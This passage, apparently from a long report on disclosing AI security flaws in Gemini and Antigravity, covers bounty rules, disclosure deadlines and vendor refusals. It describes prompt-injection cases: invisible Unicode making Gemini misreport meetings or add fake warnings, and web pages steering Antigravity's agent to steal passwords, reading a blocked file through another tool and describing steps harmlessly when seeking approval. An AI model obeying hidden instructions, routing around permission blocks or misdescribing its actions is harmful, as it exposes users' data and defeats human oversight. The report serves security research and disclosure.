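The competition counted every attempt, including people's early guesses, and the two studies used different tasks, so the rise from 8.5 to 56.3 percent doesn't show that Gemini became easier to attack. Comparisons within each study are more useful, though a low rate doesn't always reflect good security. OSS-120B did better than the GPT models partly because it could handle less text and missed some of the planted instructions.

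The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro in an agent built with Google's development kit. The result is therefore better evidence about the model than about the Gemini app, where Google adds its own classifiers and confirmations. Google has also released newer models, so a tester who wants to know how well the current app resists an attack still has to test the app.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed. Some situations must therefore have been much harder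 to attack than others, which an average rate doesn't show. In a restricted programming environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

### Checking that a repair works

Google tests a repair by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with the new defence on and then off. Gavish says the other conditions stay the same, so staff can attribute a change in the attacks' success rate to the defence. Google hasn't published these rates for individual flaws, so the reporter's own retest is often the only outside evidence of whether a repair works.

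How many times a reporter needs to repeat the attack depends on the repair. If Google has removed the channel through which data leaked, a few attempts may be enough to confirm that nothing reaches the test server. If Google has only made the model more resistant, the reporter has to compare success rates before and after the repair, which takes more attempts.

Suppose an attack worked in 8 of 20 new chats before the repair and in 2 of 20 afterwards. If the success rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The repair has probably helped, but the attack still works. The reporter should send Google both counts and the test dates, and ask whether the team plans to do more.

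## When and how researchers publish

Google allows people to publish the flaws they report if they give it reasonable notice. Anyone who wants a reward must also give Google time to fix the flaw before publishing. Google does not otherwise try to control what researchers disclose or how, and describes its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers can also send drafts to Google, whose staff regularly comment on them and help clarify them.

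This rule dates from 2010, when Google began offering rewards. Google does not specify how many days are "reasonable" when it explains the rule. Under the original terms, it asked for advance, private notice and usually refused to pay anyone who had told a third party, unless they needed to tell others to get the flaw fixed, for example because it affected several vendors. Google (2010) also invited outside researchers to set publication deadlines and said it expected to meet the same standards itself. It admitted that it had sometimes missed reasonable deadlines because of complex code or mix-ups, and said it had been happy for researchers to publish in those cases.

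Google will soon publish some reports itself. Google's *Expanding Transparency* applies to reports submitted to the Google & Alphabet VRP from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. Google will wait at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed, and at least a week after telling the researcher about the reward, before publishing. Researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits. Reports from special events and grants stay private because they may concern unreleased products.

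The announcement doesn't mention the AI VRP, so it is unclear whether it covers reports about Gemini. If it does, a report of a rogue action or data leak that earned a large reward would qualify, but reports in the abuse categories would not, because they earn at most $7,500 even with the full bonus.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It publishes what it finds on a fixed schedule. From 2021 until November 2026, it followed a rule called 90+30, which gave a vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor met that deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Otherwise, the team published on day 90, although a vendor that was nearly ready could get another 14 days.

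The team adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months under the earlier arrangement and that some never came. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, or 96.9 percent in all. These figures show that 90 days was achievable for most flaws. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because vendors may have sped up for other reasons.

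In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing its reports early. Within about a week of a report, the team would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial aimed to shorten a delay that users rarely see, such as when a chip maker has finished a fix but the phone makers that use its chips haven't shipped it. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask for the fix. Security writer Bruce Schneier expressed "mixed feelings" about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

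Willis conceded that early notice of a flaw might bring unwelcome attention to a vendor that has no downstream customers and is the only one able to fix it. Google is largely in that position with the Gemini web app, which it runs and repairs itself. Early notice would be more useful for Gemini CLI or the Vertex AI software, which other companies install and build on.

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a simpler rule, under which it publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons, all related to language models. Attackers can find the same flaws sooner. They can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the 30 days for installation gave users a false sense of secrecy. And the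 team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

| Vendor releases a fix | 90+30 | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| On day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| On day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
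| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, the team waits longer than it used to before publishing a flaw that the vendor fixes quickly, unless the vendor asks it to publish sooner. The new rule is stricter only for fixes that arrive after day 60. Google still allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

Vendors objected that cutting Project Zero's deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that a tight deadline might push a company to fix a flaw Project Zero reported before a more serious one from someone else, or to give up on the deadline altogether. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps.

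On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed 57 flaws that the team had reported that year and vendors had fixed. Vendors had fixed 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60, so a 30-day rule would have made two-thirds of these flaws public before vendors fixed them. Another six flaws were unfixed and past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones or Android. Google had known about two of those five for 231 days.

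Security professionals disagree about whether the shorter deadlines are fair. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. The log is consistent with this, and most of the slow repairs it lists were by makers of phones, chips and commercial software. But volunteers could still burn out while meeting the deadlines, so Silvanovich's figures don't settle Hutchins's point.

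Anthropic followed Project Zero three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers flaws that its staff find in other people's software and report on or after 1 January 2027. Vendors will get 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic will agree to a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure. Silvanovich rejects severity as a guide to timing because it doesn't affect whether an attacker will find the flaw.

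These deadlines don't bind an outsider who reports a flaw in Gemini, but they make it hard for Google to call 90 days' notice unreasonable.

### How long the Gemini cases took

The table sets out six of the findings described earlier. A dash marks a missing date.

| Finding | Reported | Repaired | Published | Report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable, browsing tool | 16 April 2025 | 18 June 2025 | Later in 2025 | 63 days |
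| Noma, GeminiJack | June 2025 | November 2025 | By 9 December 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
| Nassi and colleagues, poisoned invitations | – | Before publication | 2025 | – |
| Miggo, calendar invitation | – | – | January 2026 | – |
| Unit 42, Chrome panel | – | Early January 2026 | 2026, after the repair | – |
| Pillar, Gemini CLI allowlist | April 2026 | April 2026 | 2026 | 29 days at most |

Accounts differ on whether Noma reported the flaw in May or June, but June is better supported. SecurityWeek attributes a May date to Noma. SC Media, which corresponded with Noma's head of security research, gives June, and Infosecurity Magazine says that Noma discovered the flaw in June and reported it the same day. The flaw was published no later than 9 December, when Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) called it newly disclosed.

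Google took at least 124 days to deal with GeminiJack, counting from 30 June to 1 November. Project Zero would have published the details about a month before the repair, but Noma waited and worked with Google on it. Google would have met a 90-day deadline for the flaw Tenable reported, but missed a 60-day one by three days. It dealt with the flaw Pillar reported in under a month, perhaps because the tool needed a specific code change and a stranger could have used the flaw to alter Google's own software.

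These cases can't show how quickly Google usually repairs Gemini, because they include only published flaws. Researchers normally wait for a repair before publishing, so the slowest repairs are likely to be missing. Quick repairs of minor flaws are probably missing too, since few people write about them. Google received more than 70 AI reports at its Tokyo event alone, so six cases are a very small share. The cases also involve different products and teams, so their average repair time would mean little.

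### How much of the attack to show

Researchers must decide how much of an attack to publish. Project Zero usually releases its proof-of-concept code, which lets defenders test whether a patch works, look for signs of an attack and decide which updates to install first. The team accepts that criminals read the code too, but argues that it typically covers only one step of an attack and that the rest takes considerable skill.

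That argument is weaker for a prompt injection, because the proof of concept may be a single paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can paste into an email. Project Zero observes that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for published flaws that need little further work, and a working injection fits that description.

How much researchers can safely publish depends on how Google fixed the flaw. Publishing the text of the attack is reasonably safe if Google has closed the channel through which the data left. If Google has only made the attack less likely to succeed, it is safer to explain where the attacker placed the text, what Gemini did and how the data got out, and to share the exact wording only with Google. Other researchers then can't repeat the test precisely, but they can still check the mechanism with harmless text of their own.

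Gemini CLI is a special case because anyone can read its source code. Project Zero treats a public source code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nobody labels it a security fix, because attackers study such changes. Once Google has posted the patch, withholding the explanation mainly deprives users of a reason to update.

### Waiting for other vendors

When a flaw affects several vendors, publishing after the first one fixes it endangers the other vendors' users. But waiting for the last vendor can delay publication indefinitely, and in the meantime the fastest vendor's customers don't learn about the flaw. The researcher can limit the wait by setting a publication date at the start and telling every vendor.

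A company that doesn't reply should not be able to stop the disclosure process. From January, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, down from 30. Researchers without a large company behind them can ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

Telling too many people is also risky. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication, even if the flaw affects them, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For a Gemini flaw, this is a reason to tell only the companies that can fix it, not those that merely use the product.

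Researchers can publish in two stages, first describing one vendor's repaired flaw and leaving out the part that carries over to other products. This suits a flaw such as Miggo's, which leaked data through a feature of one company's calendar. It works less well for a general technique, such as making an instruction wait for the user's next message before Gemini acts on it, because anyone who learns of the technique can try it on any assistant.

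### CVE numbers for online services

CVE numbers work best for software that people install. An administrator looks up the number, checks which versions have the flaw and updates any affected copies. But Google changes the Gemini app's servers for everyone at once, and customers have no version to check. A CVE number would still help a company record that its data was exposed for a time.

Google is a CVE numbering authority, an organisation that may assign CVE numbers. It says it will issue them on request for valid vulnerabilities within its remit. A researcher who wants one should ask, preferably before publishing, so that the first articles can include it.

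Google also assigns CVE numbers to flaws that customers don't have to fix. In a bulletin published on 20 February 2026, Google Cloud listed a CVE number for the first Vertex AI storage flaw and told customers they did not need to do anything. The storage flaw in Gemini Enterprise also received a number. Both flaws were conventional programming errors. A useful CVE entry is harder to write for a prompt injection, because there may be no faulty line of code to identify and the fix may only lower the attack's success rate.

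### How users learn about a silent repair

When Google repairs an online service, users don't have to install anything and don't notice the change, but some have good reason to want to know about it. A company that used Gemini Enterprise in the months before the GeminiJack repair might want to search its records for documents with hidden instructions. It can do so only if somebody tells it what to look for and which dates to cover.

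Cloud customers can subscribe to Google's security bulletins, but people who use the consumer app depend largely on researchers' articles and the press. Those accounts may be incomplete. Noma told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of its GeminiJack fix. Without those details, customers can't easily judge whether Google removed the cause or only made the attack harder. Google's plan to publish reports that earned high rewards would help, if it extends to Gemini.

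Users also need to know whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. In *Escaping the Doom Loop*, Google commits to disclosing publicly when it has evidence that someone has exploited vulnerabilities in its products. It may not have that evidence, however, because a successful injection can look like an ordinary request in the records. Google has not always been open about its own tests. Intrusions occurred during its tests of Gemini in May 2026, but it confirmed them only in September, after a press report.

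### Publishing early or waiting

The main argument for a short deadline is the risk of rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw while the vendor is fixing it. Suppose that chance is 10 percent a month, which makes it 27 percent over three months (1 − 0.9³). If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30 percent, the three-month chance becomes 66 percent, and one month carries more risk than three months did before.

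These percentages are invented, but rediscovery seems to have become more common. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery among the flaws its models find, and Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Duplicates are an imperfect measure because Google doesn't say how its total number of reports has changed, and because many duplicates come from people who run similar tools on the same products, although attackers can run those tools too.

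The case for delaying publication is stronger when the details would give attackers something they can use immediately and users can't protect themselves. An unrepaired prompt injection in Gemini often meets both conditions. A user could disconnect Gmail or Calendar, but most people will never read the warning, and an attacker only needs to copy the published text. It is still worth setting Google a deadline, because otherwise it can keep postponing a difficult repair. If the deadline passes, the researcher can announce that the flaw exists, what it puts at risk and which setting reduces the danger, but withhold the working prompt.

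Researchers have little reason to delay publication once an online service is fully fixed, because everyone gets the fix at the same time without having to install an update. For Chrome or Gemini CLI, waiting a few weeks gives users time to update, although Silvanovich's argument about patches suggests that this delay now protects them much less than it used to.

Security companies have commercial reasons to publish, and this benefits readers to some extent. A company that expects publicity will pay its staff to spend weeks on Gemini and write up the result in detail. A memorable name, such as "GeminiJack" for a retrieval flaw in Gemini Enterprise, also helps people find and discuss a flaw that has no CVE number.

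Companies name the findings they want to promote, so a name is a poor guide to severity. They may also time an article for a conference or product launch for the same reason. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma had described its findings accurately, which is better evidence than the name or the video. Where the vendor hasn't commented, readers can look for the dates of the report and the repair, and for the number of attempts.

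## Findings that vendors decline to fix

A vendor can decide separately whether a report describes a security flaw, whether to pay for it and whether to change the product. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (NDevTK, 2026) lists a $500 reward from Google for a way to disguise an email's recipient in Gmail's Android app. The entry is marked "WAI", which appears to mean "working as intended". If so, Google paid for the finding but did not change the app. More often, the vendor answers no to all three questions at once and gives the researcher a reason in a sentence or two.

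### Deceiving the user

FireTail, which sells software for monitoring companies' use of AI, found that an outsider could give Gemini instructions that its user couldn't see. The instructions are written in Unicode characters that screens don't display but a language model still receives, a technique researchers call ASCII smuggling. According to Cyber Security News, FireTail reported the finding to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" response.

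*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail's researcher vict0ni, illustrates the harm with calendar invitations. The calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini told the invited user that the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also make Gemini report a false organiser and a different meeting link. The user did not have to accept the invitation first.

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the technique "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something harmful) and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Anyone can already send an invitation with a lie in plain text, so Google's argument has some merit for the false organiser. But a user can inspect a visible lie. With this technique, the calendar shows one thing and Gemini, which the user has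 some reason to trust, reports another.

Hidden text can also mislead a model, contrary to the assumption in the reply that it can only mislead a person. Without needing to deceive a person, Johann Rehberger used invisible characters in November 2025 to make Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, download and run a program, as he reports in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*.

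ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted FireTail's test, evidently because their vendors chose to remove the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek were as vulnerable as Gemini. Microsoft had already dealt with the technique in Copilot in 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. Piao and colleagues cite earlier researchers who reported a similar attack with imperceptible characters to several makers of language software, most of whom did not fix it at the time.

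Google doesn't seem to have changed its mind. Rehberger says he first reported the weakness when Gemini was still called Bard, and that by November 2025 Google had not addressed it in the model or the API, so every product built on Gemini had it too. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes a related test with text hidden inside an emoji. Gemini and Grok followed the hidden text, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. This is weaker evidence of danger than the calendar test, because Gemini couldn't read the text until the testers explained how to decode it. An attacker would have to give Gemini that explanation too, and somebody might see it.

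In July 2025, Mozilla's 0DIN published *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), which describes a similar deception. Invisible text in an email could make Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. The warning appeared to come from Google and could urge the reader to call a phone number. 0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email to thousands of people, but each recipient would still have to ask for a summary and believe it.

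Figueroa does not report that Google refused to fix the flaw. Google had already published defences against such attacks, but the technique still worked. One of those defences, removing suspicious links, wouldn't catch a phone number, for example. Figueroa recommends stripping invisible text before the model reads it. Removing everything that a human reader can't see would also fix the flaw FireTail found.

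### Working as intended

*Double Agent*, by Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber, describes two ways for someone with limited rights in a company's Vertex AI project to gain much wider ones. Both methods exploit service agents, accounts that Google creates and manages so that its cloud services can act for the customer. Google often gives these accounts broad permissions across a project, and anyone who takes control of a machine that uses one can use those permissions.

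In the first method, someone with permission to update an AI agent adds code to it and then reads the chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and possibly sensitive files. The second method involves Ray, software that spreads machine learning work over many computers. Someone with a read-only role could take full control of the main machine in a Ray cluster, and from there read and change the project's data.

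Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but also forwarded the report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed. It had already fixed the calendar flaw that Miggo found, which The Hacker News covered in the same article. The most likely reason for the difference is how much access the attacker needs. Anyone with the victim's email address could send the invitation used in Miggo's attack, whereas XM Cyber's attack requires an existing account inside the victim's company.

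That is a fair defence of the agent update, because permission to change an agent's code is close to permission to run code, and a company should give it only to people it trusts. The defence is much weaker for Ray. An administrator who gives a colleague a role called "Viewer" has no reason to suspect that the role also lets the colleague control a machine.

Unit 42 later found another risk in the default permissions of Vertex AI's service agents. Google now recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, with only the permissions it needs, according to Security Point Break (2026). This is closer to the researchers' position, but customers have to make the change themselves, and those that never read the advice keep the broad default permissions.

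### Antigravity and the known issues

On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a programming environment in which an AI agent writes code, runs commands and browses the web. Researchers were reporting flaws within a day, and Google told several of them that it already knew about the flaws they had reported.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how hidden instructions on a web page could make Antigravity's agent collect passwords and private code and send them to an attacker. The default settings barred the agent from reading the password file, so it read the file with a different tool. PromptArmor did not report this to Google because Google had indicated it knew about such risks. Antigravity warns new users about data theft when they first open it.

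PromptArmor considers the warning inadequate. Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval. Few users will be watching when something goes wrong.

Other researchers did submit reports. Google told one, who uses the name P1njc70r, that a leak through images was intended behaviour, according to Willison (2025) in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. Adam Swanda, writing as deadbits (2025) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, got the same answer a day after reporting that text on a web page could pass for a privileged message from the application. He thought the known issue Google cited differed slightly from his, but he could see why a vendor might treat all such injections as one risk.

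Some of the flaws in Antigravity came from code that Google had licensed from another company, Windsurf, for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several of them to Windsurf in May 2025, and they were still exploitable in Antigravity six months later. He guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard. Google said on its public list of known issues that it was working on fixes, but it paid no reward for reports of anything on the list.

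*Forced Descent* (2025), by Mindgard, another security company, describes how a malicious project could install a command that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after the user had removed and reinstalled the program. Google closed the report after two days as intended behaviour and a known issue. Mindgard objected that neither of the two known issues Google listed matched its report. One concerned data theft. The other concerned code execution when the agent may run commands automatically, and Google's page asked people to report attacks that worked with that setting off, as Mindgard's did.

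Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November it widened the wording of the data theft entry without telling Mindgard, which published its account that day. Google then wrote that the product team would evaluate the flaw. It did not think the flaw was severe enough for a reward, but said its panel would take a closer look. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, records no final decision.

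The dispute is about what counts as knowing about a flaw. Google knew that text on a web page could mislead Antigravity's agent, but not necessarily every way to exploit this. PromptArmor's attack, for example, relied on a default list of permitted websites that included one where anyone can record incoming visits. Google could remove that site without solving prompt injection. When a list of known issues discourages people from reporting, the vendor misses easy fixes like this one. But it would make little sense to pay everyone who rewords the same injection in a product's first week.

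Google was more receptive to a finding by Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. He showed that malicious instructions could run code even in Antigravity's Strict Mode, a setting for the most cautious users that limits network access, prevents the agent from writing outside the project and confines its commands to a sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) traces the flaw to a file search tool that did not check its input properly. Lisichkin reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it 53 days later and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop.

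The general weakness remained after that repair. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) used hidden instructions on a web page to get Antigravity to leak a secret key they had planted. Antigravity asked for the user's approval first, but it described the step in harmless terms and showed neither the command nor the destination. Odson and Morris argue that vendors classify such attacks as expected behaviour partly because they assume a person will notice something wrong. A person who sees only the agent's description has little chance of noticing.

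### Whether to pay for jailbreaks

Google excludes all jailbreaks from its rewards, regardless of the quality of the report. It gave three reasons in its 2024 review. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, so the rule of paying only the first reporter is hard to apply. And any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all.

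Judging harm by the session alone is unreliable, since a user can act on a dangerous answer elsewhere. Google has difficulty measuring that harm. Anthropic and OpenAI measure it in their closed bounties by choosing the forbidden questions beforehand and checking the answers, so nobody has to identify a victim. This works for dangerous biology because few people would dispute that a correct answer is harmful. With insults or lock-picking, a vendor would have to decide each time how much the answer mattered.

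If one tester hid a forbidden question in a play and another hid it in a film script, Google would have to decide whether the second report was a duplicate. OpenAI's early biology contests avoided this problem by paying only the first person to succeed. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so it still has to judge what counts as new. 0DIN sorts reports by technique, such as "Deceptive Formatting" for the false security warning, and scores their social impact separately. Sorting by technique helps reviewers begin to identify duplicates, but two attacks of the same type may need different fixes.

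The endless supply of jailbreaks is a weaker reason to exclude them than it seems, because prompt injections may be endless too and Google pays for those that do enough harm. A single report can also help Google train against similar attacks. Cost is a better reason. At Anthropic's top rate, a hundred new universal jailbreaks would cost $3.5 million, roughly what Google paid for all flaws in its cloud services in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI limit their costs by vetting applicants and restricting the subject. Their bounties show that a company can pay for a narrow and severe kind of jailbreak, but they provide little evidence about whether Google could afford to open its public programme to all jailbreaks.

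Google said in the same review that researchers had consistently asked it to do more about jailbreaks. Google planned research grants in response, but it is unclear whether it ever awarded them. The AI rules it introduced in October 2025 still exclude jailbreaks from rewards.

### The case for accepting every flaw

A vendor can accept reports of jailbreaks without paying for them. Some researchers want companies to accept reports of all kinds of flaws, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) argues for broader reporting. Piao and colleagues describe calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. Some of these proposals also cover bias, misuse and whether a system does what its maker claims.

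Google's Antigravity is an example of the supply chain problem. Rehberger had told Windsurf about its flaws, but Google shipped Antigravity, which is based on the same code, without fixing them. A shared reporting system might have alerted Google before the launch, although someone there would still have had to act on the warning.

Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents linked to 47 vendors. Many involved content problems, which suggests that security programmes miss a good deal of harm. The sample probably overstates the share of such problems, because journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, and they are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a silent theft from a mailbox. Even so, people had reported real harms that many vendors' security policies do not cover.

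The argument for a narrow scope is that security engineers would handle the reports. They can close a leak but can't do much about biased medical advice, and time spent on such advice delays fixes for leaks. Staff already struggle with the volume of invalid reports. A narrow scope also makes it easier for testers to predict whether a finding will qualify.

Some also argue that existing programmes need no special rules for AI. On this view, which Piao and colleagues call outcome-oriented, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This approach covers Miggo's calendar attack well, but not biased advice, which violates no security guarantee.

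A separate team could handle such reports. OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks partly serve this purpose. Google relies on feedback buttons, which give a researcher little basis for contesting a decision. Mindgard could contest Google's refusal because it had a numbered ticket and a written reason. A common form such as FLARE-AI would help reports reach the right company but would not make them easier to assess.

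### After a refusal

A researcher can start by checking whether the vendor's reason applies to the finding. Mindgard got its report reopened within a day by comparing its attack with the text of the known issues. If the vendor calls a flaw social engineering, the researcher can try to show that the attack takes data from the account, or changes something in it, without deceiving anyone. If the vendor says that a feature works as intended, it may have promised something different in its documentation, as Google did for Antigravity's Strict Mode. Researchers can do all of this with test accounts. If they can't find stronger evidence, the vendor may have been right.

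A declined report about an AI feature may also belong in Google's Chrome or cloud programme, and 0DIN invites reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections in other companies' products. The researcher should read the confidentiality terms before submitting and mention the earlier refusal in the report. Payment from 0DIN doesn't oblige Google to fix the flaw.

An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC cannot force a repair either, but it can ask a vendor to reconsider and warn other vendors. Using a coordinator would suit a weakness like the invisible characters, which still affected several companies' assistants after other companies had dealt with it. Google would then have to explain its decision to a coordinator that knows what its competitors did.

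The remaining option is to publish, which Google's policy allows. Swanda published five days after his report was refused. Researchers normally wait so that the vendor can finish a fix, and they no longer have that reason if the vendor doesn't plan one. But users are still exposed, so a refusal is a poor reason to publish a working attack. Rehberger left the attack text out of his article on Antigravity. Mindgard included its attack text while Google was reconsidering the report, and wrote that it could find no setting that would protect users. Including the text made it easier for other researchers to check Mindgard's claim, but it also let attackers copy the attack.

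Publicity may also lead a vendor to reconsider, although the Mindgard case is ambiguous. Google sent its message about the product team on the day the article appeared, but it had reopened the report four days earlier.

An article about an unrepaired flaw is most useful if readers can use it to protect themselves. Shparaga and Hasson tell administrators which kinds of access to restrict. Rehberger advises Antigravity's users to stop it from running commands automatically and approve each one themselves. Willison suggests giving programming agents only the passwords and keys of test accounts with strict spending limits, so a thief gets little of value.
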